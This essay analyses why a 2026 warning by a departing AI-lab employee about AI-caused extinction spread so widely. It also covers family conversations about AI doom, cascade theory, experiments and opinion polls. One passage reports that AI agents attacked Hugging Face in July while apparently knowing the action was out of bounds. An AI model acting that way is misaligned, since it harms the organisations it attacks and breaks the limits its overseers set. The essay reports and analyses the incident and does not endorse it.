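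Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would take the first step as well, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. paddo replies that the two agree only about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a New Indian Express columnist doubts that anyone could enforce even the milder plan. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same as one that is answering ordinary questions.

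Coxon's post had collected nearly all of its views by the time Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay cannot have caused the original spread, though it did keep the story going for another week. Radio New Zealand's 16 September explanation of why everyone was "suddenly freaking out", in IT Brief New Zealand's *Why is everyone talking about AI and the end of the world?* (2026), began with Amodei's essay and then turned to Coxon.

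### Whether the replies made the difference

paddo thinks the post spread because of what happened underneath it. When earlier researchers resigned, their old colleagues stayed silent. This time the head of alignment science agreed in public and attached a number, which made one man's complaint look like a disclosure by the company. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, reacted in just this way. He had heard such claims from former employees before and found the responses from current ones more shocking.

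Insiders had confirmed the danger before, in the one-sentence statement of 2023 and the staff letter of July 2026, but neither spread like Coxon's post. Confirmation by senior people was therefore not enough by itself. Hubinger's reply was blunter. The 2023 statement used the phrase "a global priority", which a reader can take as committee language. Hubinger wrote "kill all humans", with an exclamation mark, and admitted that there was no plan.

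This is hard to check mainly because of the timing. If Hubinger replied within minutes, almost every view came after his reply, including views from people who never saw it. X could settle much of this with data it already has. Minute-by-minute view counts would show whether Coxon's post spread faster after Hubinger replied, and X could also work out what share of the post's viewers saw the reply.

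paddo also borrows a term for what happened among the staff, "preference cascade", from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. People who have kept a view to themselves see others voice it, and then do so too, so that opinion seems to shift overnight although nobody has changed their mind. That fits Coxon's remark about private fear. It fits less well with the record, because Amodei and others had been giving Axios similar warnings for years, and surveys had long shown that many AI researchers took extinction seriously. The public may simply not have been listening.

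### Anger about data centres, power bills and jobs

Lichtenberg attributes the wider spread mostly to the audience. Public anger that was missing when Hinton left Google had built up by September 2026, and it was often about the enormous data centres that AI companies need. These use a great deal of electricity, and neighbours blamed them for rising bills. Three separate opinion trackers found that Americans went from an even three-way split on data centres to majority opposition in February and March 2026.

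The later figures he cites show wide opposition to data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent said it was not a good thing to build them rapidly, and 77 per cent worried about the price of electricity. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov each found at least 71 per cent opposed to a data centre in their area, which is more opposition than nuclear plants attract. Local campaigns blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about 130 billion dollars, in the first quarter of the year. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both welcomed the industry, but over the summer both moved to pause or restrict it.

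People who already resent a company are quicker to believe the worst of it and to pass it on. But none of these polls included a question about extinction, and people can be angry about an electricity bill without thinking that AI will kill everyone. Public anger may have been necessary for the September warning to spread so far, but two earlier warnings show that it was not sufficient. Mrinank Sharma's warning of February 2026 came just as opinion was turning, and it reached far fewer people. The July letter came months after the turn and had nothing like Coxon's effect.

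Data on who shared the post could help test this. If the post spread because of the backlash, people who had earlier complained online about data centres should have reposted it more often than similar people who hadn't. It should also have spread further near disputed projects and drawn less attention in countries with little backlash. The warning got wide coverage in India, Britain and New Zealand, but that is weak evidence against the theory because newspapers everywhere copy big American stories.

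### What became public over the summer

The news about AI had also changed. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation on 26 August. Anthropic acknowledged similar but less severe incidents. People who had treated "loss of control" as science fiction now had a real example. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, told Radio New Zealand it was fortunate that the example had come without anyone being severely harmed.

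Many people only partly understood the attack. Outlook India said an AI agent carried it out in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", when Hugging Face was actually the victim, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an "experiment". But a garbled account could cause as much alarm as an accurate one, perhaps more.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks years of warnings about AI risk failed to catch on because the public was not receptive. He says two events in 2026 changed that: the Hugging Face attack and an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. Smith lists the same two events among his guesses. Lambert is not frightened by the agents behind the attack, because he thinks they were trying to do their assigned task and used skills nobody knew they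 had. One of his readers objected that the agents had known the attack was out of bounds, according to the investigators, and that this had rarely stopped them.

This explanation fits the dates better than the one about data centres. Leike and Sharma resigned before the attack. The July letter came just after it, but the fuller reports came out only at the end of August, less than two weeks before Coxon posted. The mathematical result was also recent. A researcher could look for further evidence in the post's 19,600 replies and in what people wrote when they shared it. If many of them mentioned Hugging Face and few mentioned electricity, the summer's incidents would look more important than the backlash. The opposite result would support Lichtenberg's explanation. But people don't always know what has made them receptive, so even a careful count would leave some doubt.

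### Preparation and luck

The launch of Coxon's warning can look like a well-run campaign. He had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal, which published 18 minutes before his thread, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to critics whose findings paddo reports. Interconnects suspects that he had also told safety groups beforehand and asked them to spread the word. On the day of the thread, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast.

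Neither writer sees anything sinister in the preparation. People who leave a job with a public message often talk to a newspaper first, and Amodei's essay had a prepared launch too. Preparation also explains only the first hour or so of the spread. Lambert believes that nobody involved, including Coxon, expected what followed, and many exclusives that friendly accounts promote are forgotten within a day.

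The remaining explanation is luck. X's software shows people more of what others are already responding to, so a small early lead can grow into a huge one. A large account might share one post when many people are online and miss a very similar post six months later. Lichtenberg mentions the timing of the algorithm and the choice of early sharers as possible accidents of this kind. If he is right, some of the gap between Coxon's 169 million views and Sharma's one million was due to chance.

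Luck is the hardest of these explanations to test, because nobody can repeat the events of 8 September. The nearest substitute would be to compare the final reach of many posts with similar authors, subjects and numbers of shares in their first half hour. If their reach varied wildly, chance would explain much of the spread of Coxon's post, but preparation would matter more if nearly all of them spread far.

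### The suspicion of marketing

Anthropic was weeks away from its first public sale of shares, which commentators expected to value the company at about two trillion dollars. Many people therefore read Hubinger's post as either a dreadful blunder or calculated fear marketing, Axios reported. The writer Cory Doctorow and Timnit Gebru repeated the complaints of 2023 that such stories help AI companies raise money and distract from present harms. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* described "They're just trying to scare us" as the reflex response among left-leaning critics of AI, and called it too easy. Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the industry, thought Coxon's account was plausible but its timing exaggerated.

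The accusation in its crude form fails for Coxon. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). (paddo cites a claim that he joined only in July, but Coxon's own figure of four months at Anthropic fits the company's six-month rule.) He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could raise suspicion because OpenAI competes with Anthropic, but he accused both companies.

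Coxon gave up shares, but Hubinger and Marks stayed in their jobs, so they could still be suspected of advertising for the company. What they wrote would make a strange advertisement, though. A company that wants to seem powerful might boast that its product is dangerous, but it would hardly volunteer that it has no plan for controlling the next one. In its official statement that week, Anthropic instead praised its "strongest safeguards", as a company does when it wants to reassure people. A subtler version of the charge is that the companies want regulation because they can afford it and smaller rivals can't. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who held that an industry usually acquires the regulation it lives under. That argument applies better to Amodei's essay than to a late-night reply on X.

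Later events have not settled whether anyone planned the September posts to help Anthropic's business. The share sale went ahead in the autumn, and by 20 November the new investors had been warned, according to *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, to $98.85, after dipping below their offer price of $83 the week before, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). So investors do not seem to mind a cautious company, and may even like one. This gives some support to the view that warnings are good for business, but it is not evidence that the posts were planned for that purpose. Messages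 from before 8 September would be evidence if they showed that Anthropic's managers knew Coxon was about to post or had approved Hubinger's reply.

Such messages, if anyone found them, would explain why the warning appeared but not why it spread so far. AI companies wanted investors in 2024 too, yet Leike's post that year spread far less.

### Two kinds of cascade

All of these explanations leave out the effect of repetition itself. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade". People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily it comes to mind, so a fear seems more plausible as others repeat it, which leads more people to repeat it. People with doubts may also keep quiet to avoid looking callous or ignorant, so others hear fewer doubts. In September a person might have met Hubinger's sentence on X, then in a newspaper, then in Hinton's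 interview, then from a worried friend, and would have felt warned four times even though three of the warnings were the same.

Kuran and Sunstein do not assume that the fear is mistaken, and Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described a different process, the "information cascade". In such a cascade, a crowd can end up wrong even though everyone reasons correctly and nobody is swayed by vividness or afraid of looking bad.

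Suppose that a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that people decide one at a time whether to accept it. Each person has a private clue that is right 60 per cent of the time, and can see what earlier people decided but not their clues. The first person follows her own clue. The second makes the same decision if his clue agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because he then has one clue on each side.

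| First two decisions | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) | 0.48 |
| Both wrong | 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) | 0.28 |
| One right, one wrong | 1 − 0.48 − 0.28 | 0.24 |

If the first two people agreed, the third should join them whatever her own clue is. The first decision is worth one full clue. The second is worth a bit less, since it may have come from the coin, but together they outweigh her single clue. The fourth person knows that she would have joined in any case, so he learns nothing from her decision and is in the same position as she was. He joins too, as does everyone after him, and their clues don't affect anyone's decision. If the first two disagreed, their clues cancel out and the third person decides as if she were first.

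Since a disagreement only restarts the process, the share of cascades that end up wrong is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37 per cent. That is only slightly better than the 40 per cent for one person deciding alone. If 101 people instead each voted on their own clue, without seeing the other votes, the majority would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. There is a 94 per cent chance that a cascade has begun after four people, and once it has, later followers add no information.

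This model explains only part of what happened in September. Someone who reposts a warning has not necessarily accepted it, and most people who saw Coxon's post never had to decide anything. The model fits the politicians better. Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both voiced alarm within about two days, and Interconnects suggests that some politicians were jumping on a rising issue. The experts were not simply copying others. Hinton had put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent long before Newsnight asked him, and Hubinger works on the problem every day. But their clues are not as independent as the model requires. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work for the same company and presumably read the same papers. Lambert, who thinks complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, says people at the leading laboratories work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. Three endorsements from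 the same company are therefore weaker evidence than three from people who reached their views separately.

An experiment could distinguish the two kinds of cascade. Researchers would show one group the extinction claim several times with no sign of who believes it, and another group the claim once with a list of people who do. If repetition alone raised belief, that would suggest an availability cascade; if the list raised it, that would suggest the economists' information cascade, in which people infer something from others' decisions. The kind of cascade affects how long the alarm lasts. An information cascade rests on a few early clues, so one good piece of public evidence can reverse it. The vivid fears in an availability cascade may be much harder to shift.

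Neither theory helps determine whether AI will kill anyone. In the worked example, 37 per cent of cascades are wrong, and someone who can see only the size of the crowd cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

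## How the fear enters family conversation and what it does to listeners

Most people who came across Jacob Coxon's warning saw it on a screen, but what they made of it may have depended on whom they talked to afterwards. Sociologists found a similar pattern in the 1940 presidential election, when Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet surveyed 2,400 voters in Erie County, Ohio. They interviewed 600 of them every month from May to November and the rest twice, asking what they had read or heard and whether they had changed their minds. Voters talked about politics with people around them more than they followed it in the media, and the conversations were more likely to sway them.

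Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed the idea in *Personal Influence* (1955), which drew on interviews with 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. In their "two-step flow", news goes from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow a subject closely. These leaders then pass it on to relatives, friends and neighbours, along with their own view of it. An opinion leader may just be the person in the family who reads most about a subject, and the others trust her because they know her.

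The theory fits some kinds of influence better than others. Everett Rogers, who studied how new ideas spread, cited a study in which two-thirds of people had learned of something from the mass media rather than from another person. By autumn 2026 the extinction claim was on front pages, so people seldom needed to hear of it from a relative, but a relative could add an opinion on whether to believe it.

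Baltimore Fishbowl's *Two Big Turkeys* is a column about a family gathering at Thanksgiving in November 2023. The family wondered why the New York Times had led for days with Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI. One guest then asked what AI was, and her son-in-law tried to explain it. The columnist added a story about ChatGPT's attempts to imitate or finish her own and her colleagues' writing, including one terrible poem, and concluded that literature was safe. Her account of the conversation doesn't mention extinction. Two years later, in *Your Family & Friends Have Questions About Tech & AI*, Dotan and Weber (2025) warned subscribers to their technology newsletter that relatives would treat them as "the designated explainer".

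Very few families have an AI researcher to ask, so the rest rely on relatives who read the technology news. In *Happy Thanksgiving*, a November 2026 newsletter essay, Twyman complains that humanity's fate rests on "around 5,000 people in Silicon Valley". If each of them had 30 relatives and close friends, with no overlap, they would have 150,000 listeners, or fewer than one American in 2,000.

### A researcher's letter to his family

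Nikola Jurkovic is on the technical staff of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. At Thanksgiving 2026, he posted an open letter to his family on X. He wrote that he had worried about AI for years and now felt a duty to speak up. He told them it was the first Thanksgiving "where I am not sure that we will live to the next".

The Hindi news site InKhabar summarised his reasons. AI systems had already hacked several companies in 2026, causing mostly financial harm, and he feared that incidents the next year could kill many people. AI might escape control and break into essential infrastructure, malicious people might use it to make biological weapons, or leaders might hand too much power to machines. He expected that without strict global rules, AI would begin improving itself and might overtake the smartest humans as early as the start of 2027. It might then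 pursue goals that conflict with human survival.

Jurkovic told his family that, without a major slowdown, he saw about a 50 per cent chance that humanity would be wiped out or disempowered before the end of 2030. He also told them there was a 5 to 20 per cent chance that people would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. These estimates are far more alarming than Evan Hubinger's "over 10 per cent" within a decade, but they cover different outcomes. A disempowered humanity might still be alive, and people might be unable to celebrate the holidays for reasons short of extinction.

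His advice was modest by comparison. He asked his relatives to keep about two weeks of food and water at home, and some cash in case online banking failed. Those supplies would help after a cyberattack on a power grid or a bank, but not against a superintelligence trying to wipe out humanity.

A private warning can turn back into news. Jurkovic addressed his letter to his family, but anyone on X could read it, and within days journalists were reporting it to readers in India, with small changes. India.com's *Worse than Covid?* turned his range of 5 to 20 per cent into "around a 20 per cent chance", the top of the range. For his condition about a slowdown, InKhabar used a Hindi word that usually means a recession, although he presumably meant a slowdown in AI. Both outlets did tell readers that the estimates were his own.

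A relative's warning is harder to dismiss as marketing than a chief executive's. Jurkovic works for an organisation that tests AI models but doesn't sell them, and few people would frighten their parents to promote another company's product. But his sincerity doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and relatives who trust him may find it hard to judge the estimates separately from his sincerity.

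Other people close to the subject seem to have held back with their families too. Twyman quotes David Africa, who wrote on the forum LessWrong that there was a good chance "we all die from AI or AI related causes" within about five years. Africa admitted that he often joked about this in casual conversation, but he was now asking his friends and family to think seriously about how their lives would change. His relatives may well have heard the claim from him before and ignored it because he sounded like he was joking.

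### What families quarrel about

In November 2026 journalists began to write about the family conversation itself. The New York Times ran a guide headed "How to talk with your family about A.I. doom on Thanksgiving", according to Twitchy's *NYTimes Out* (2026). Twitchy, a conservative American site, mocked the guide as a successor to the paper's 2016 advice on talking to relatives who had voted the other way, and said AI had simply replaced climate change as the thing that was going to kill everyone. A Twitchy reader who explains the news to the family will pass on the claim as a media fashion, so the second step of the flow can weaken a fear as well as spread it.

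The technology journalists Roose and Newton (2026) discussed how to have a "productive, fact-based conversation" about AI in *How to talk AI around the Thanksgiving table*, an item for NPR, the American public radio network. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that wants to spread the warning that AI could threaten human survival, gives more pointed advice. Its *How to Talk About AI Safety* acknowledges that explaining this threat can feel awkward, and offers seven tips. Its advice on being understood is sensible. Speakers should begin with values everyone shares, such as wanting new technology to be reliable, and talk about "very advanced AI" and "keeping it under control" instead of using terms like "x-risk" and "alignment".

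These guides don't show that such conversations are common, since editors publish advice on holiday quarrels every year. In a YouGov poll of 1,120 people, just over 30 per cent expected politics to come up at their Thanksgiving table in 2025, and only 11 per cent expected a political argument, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI advice for talking politics at Thanksgiving is, actually, pretty good*. The poll was about politics in general, and arguments about AI extinction are presumably rarer.

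Family arguments about AI are often about whether to use it. Wired reported on such quarrels before Thanksgiving 2026, and Omni's *Efter Trump och abort* summarised the report for Swedish readers. Sophie, a 27-year-old in North Carolina, had never used ChatGPT or Claude because she worried that AI would make people worse at thinking for themselves. She dreaded discussing it with her relatives, several of whom were enthusiastic users. Matt Lundquist, a psychologist in New York, thought these disputes were often less about the technology than about the different prospects of older and younger generations.

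Lundquist advised families to avoid the subject unless they were curious about each other's views. The Center for AI Safety wants nearly the opposite because it wants people to hear about the danger, while a psychologist may care most about a peaceful dinner.

An earlier Scientific American article, *Is This Our First AI Thanksgiving?*, was about AI-generated holiday pictures and chatbot companions, and mentioned that 72 per cent of teenagers had used AI for companionship. A report that AI has become a touchy subject at dinner could therefore be about homework, jobs or a grandchild's chatbot rather than fear of extinction.

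### Distress and plans for the future

Some people are clearly distressed. Jurkovic wrote that friends with small children feared their children might not live to start school. He also warned that AI could upset plans for the next one to five years, including studies, careers and starting a family. Twyman, who is looking forward to grandchildren and has already suggested names for them, felt "haunted" after reading essays by young researchers, whose mood was reminiscent of Twyman's relatives on their deathbeds. One essay urged AI safety researchers to seek counselling and not be shy about it.

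Other people recover quickly. In 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about his forecast that superhuman AI might arrive by 2027 and perhaps kill everyone. Douthat took the forecast seriously, and said reading it had given him about two hours of "pretty dark thoughts". Then his job required him to care about tariffs and the new pope, and his children wanted things from him, so he set it aside.

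These stories cannot show how common either reaction is. People who publish essays about their dread are not typical, and Jurkovic's friends probably hear much more about AI than most parents do. We also can't tell from these accounts whether anyone actually decided against having a child or left university, because people can fear for the future without changing their plans.

The anecdotes are about extinction, but the survey figures for parents and students are about other dangers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 poll of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Among parents, 52 per cent worried that their children might form a friendship with an AI, and 69 per cent worried about a romantic relationship with one. Among students, 60 per cent were concerned that they would struggle to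 find work in a world with AI, and 57 per cent felt daunted by the future. These answers do not show whether anyone's worry amounts to a clinical condition.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Some prominent critics have objected that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", an example discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risks. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

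The researchers ran the first study in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with a few lines of text each, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

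Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The p-value in the last column is roughly the probability of seeing a change at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted upwards because running many tests makes some chance results likely. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

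| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
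| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, about 7 per cent of its range. If the critics were right, ratings for present harms should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. That rating fell by 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly missing the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and the larger Study 3 did not replicate the drop. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

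Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction from present harms. Their article's title makes a stronger claim, but a small distraction effect could still exist. In all groups, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

Oddly, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, although they were supposed to imagine that each had happened. Perhaps people rate everything serious so high on a ten-point scale that they can't rate extinction much higher. Or perhaps many participants did not picture extinction literally when they read about it.

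The experiments also resemble family life only slightly. Participants read five headlines that didn't come from anyone they knew and answered questions in the same survey. In autumn 2026, people kept encountering the claim for weeks, sometimes from a frightened brother or daughter. The two-step flow model suggests that the claim would have a stronger effect coming from a relative, but these experiments can't confirm that.

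### Which warnings people say would move them

Worry does not always make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each round. Each person therefore saw each message about three times, and each message appeared about 3,500 times in all.

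Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. The abstract calls existential risk the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups.

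With that many comparisons, the overall order is probably reliable for the messages tested. Its meaning is less clear, because respondents always had to choose a worst message, so some theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people. The ranking also measures only what people found compelling, not whether they then did anything, such as signing a petition or calling a politician. Three short messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and a single badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme.

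The researchers' focus groups also cast some doubt on the winner. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

All four authors work in advocacy or communications, two of them at the Seismic Foundation, which had commissioned its own research on how to engage the public on AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want public pressure for regulation, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail. But the result supports the campaign they recommend, which starts with jobs and children and uses the resulting pressure to get rules that also guard against catastrophe. For example, public anger over a chatbot's part in a suicide might lead to mandatory safety tests for all powerful models. They admit it might equally lead to nothing more than an age limit on chatbots.

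The test also took place almost a year before September 2026. Respondents had not heard of AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, and extinction may have seemed more abstract to them than it would now.

### Why belief need not lead to action

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why people might hear that AI could kill everyone and carry on as before. They acknowledge that they inferred all three from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI.

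The first is that people avoid thoughts of their own death. According to what psychologists call terror management theory, people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs, and may play down or reject the reminder. The paper cites research on cancer care, where people are reluctant to talk about dying even with loved ones, and on advertising, where reminders of death made people cling to their existing views.

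This explanation looks doubtful for AI. Participants who read Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines moved slightly towards them on average, rather than rejecting them. A defensive reaction might set in after the survey, which would fit Douthat's two hours, though he blamed his job and his children. The paper also contains a counterexample. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low for years, but public interest surged in August 2025 after news of the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. People evidently do not turn away from every story about death, though it may matter that this story was about someone else's death.

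The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose a system's ability starts at 1 and doubles every four months. After four months it reaches 2, and someone who extends that gain in a straight line will expect it to reach 10 after three years, but nine doublings take it to 512. Experiments since the 1970s have repeatedly found this error, even among educated people who know about it, so of the three reasons this one has the clearest evidence as a general habit of mind. It could explain why some people doubt that superintelligence is close, but not why others already believe it is close and do nothing. Expecting linear progress in AI is also a mistake only if progress really continues to be exponential.

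The third reason is that people see no link between the danger and their own lives. This draws on the self-reference effect, which is mainly a finding about memory. People remember information better when they have related it to themselves, but remembering it doesn't necessarily lead them to act on it. The message test offers some support, because the messages about jobs and children, which concern people's own lives, did best. However, the jobs message did well even though people in the focus groups rarely saw their jobs as a political matter.

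Nuclear war is a difficult case for this third explanation, since hardly anyone alive has experienced one, yet fear of it still produced a mass movement. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that many people who saw the television film *The Day After* in 1983 remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. People have no such memories of an AI disaster. Jurkovic's letter may partly make up for that, because he wrote about next year's holidays, his friends' children and the cash in his relatives' homes.

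Another, simpler possibility is that a person who believes the warning doesn't know what to do about it. Jurkovic's relatives can buy rice and bottled water in an afternoon, but they can't write the strict global rules that he thinks could prevent the worst.

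## What opinion polls say people believe

In April 2023, 46 per cent of Americans told the polling company YouGov (2023) that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The same month, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, and only about 4 per cent picked AI. These results are compatible, because someone can be somewhat concerned about AI and still think that nuclear war, which 42 per cent picked, is more likely to kill everyone.

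Both figures date from a few months after ChatGPT came out, more than three years before Jacob Coxon resigned. They still provide a baseline for later polls, and the 2023 pollsters made an unusual effort to find out how much their own questions affected the answers.

### How the question changes the answer

Part of the gap comes from the word "concerned". Rethink Priorities points out that people may use it to report how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still honestly answer "somewhat concerned" because it would be so bad. Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately. It estimated that 72 per cent of Americans worried little or not at all in daily life about any negative effects of AI, and fewer than 10 per cent worried a lot.

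Answers also depend on the time frame in the question. When YouGov asked how likely AI was to end humanity, without giving a time frame, 44 per cent said it was at least somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities gave time frames, 9 per cent thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22 per cent within 50. The 9 per cent is the closest the 2023 polls come to measuring belief in Evan Hubinger's later warning about the next decade, though his figure of "over 10 per cent" may be lower than what most people mean by "moderately likely".

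Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years at least moderately likely, because people who are afraid of looking unhinged may still report honestly on others. The median guess was 13 per cent, a little above the 9 per cent who said they held that view themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their own fear, or they may have overestimated other people's.

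Fewer people mention AI when the pollster doesn't bring it up. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked British adults to write down three likely causes of extinction, and about 9 per cent wrote AI or robots. When YouGov gave Britons a list of causes in 2023, about 17 per cent chose AI. Most people chose only two causes from YouGov's list, which should have lowered AI's share, so the list itself probably raised it. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when they see it. Or they may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly.

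After critics complained that its first poll had led people towards alarm, YouGov ran another a few days later with a new sample. In the first poll, YouGov had asked whether AI would become smarter than people and quoted the March 2023 open letter on "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. In the second, it began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause, moved the question about the letter later and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Ten per cent chose that answer, but the share who were concerned was again 46 per cent.

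The new poll also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 per cent each), a pandemic (53 per cent) and climate change (52 per cent). A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, which suggests that people readily say they are "somewhat concerned". Only 43 per cent were concerned about humanity ending at all, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it, even though extinction by AI is one of the ways humanity could end. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific story more likely than the general case that includes it.

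Some changes of wording make little difference. YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. One had no arguments, another quoted the open letter, and the third quoted both the letter and its critics. Support for a pause ranged only from 57 to 61 per cent across the three versions.

### Polls taken after the warning

The London firm Public First began a poll for Politico on 13 September 2026, five days after Coxon's post. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent of American adults thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) used the poll to justify its headline, since the three groups add up to 63 per cent, but people who see a moderate risk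 may not be terrified. In the same poll, 26 per cent thought AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and that even more worried about people misusing it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between the two, and 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, against 33 per cent for autonomous AI agents. The public therefore tends to fear something close to the weapons route more than loss of control, which was Coxon and Hubinger's main warning.

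Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. A week later, a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by CNA found that 62 per cent of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind. An October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. It is easier to agree that AI could potentially threaten human survival than that the risk of extinction is high, so the lower figures do not mean that Americans became less worried within a few weeks. Fewer still, 17 per cent, told Public First that destruction was almost certain.

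Another poll, taken before the surge, is useful for comparison. In May and June 2026 the American magazine The Argument asked voters whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 27 per cent said it was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

The table lists the main polls. Quotation marks show a pollster's exact words, and the other questions are paraphrases.

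| Date | Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 (history) | YouGov | 20,810 US adults | Concern at "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 7–11 April 2023 (history) | YouGov | 1,000 US adult citizens | Nearly the same, after different earlier questions | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| April 2023 (history) | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 US adults | Single most likely cause of human extinction, from a list | 4% chose AI |
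| 31 July–2 August 2024 | Rethink Priorities | 1,452 British adults | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | 9% named AI |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument (Jain) | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
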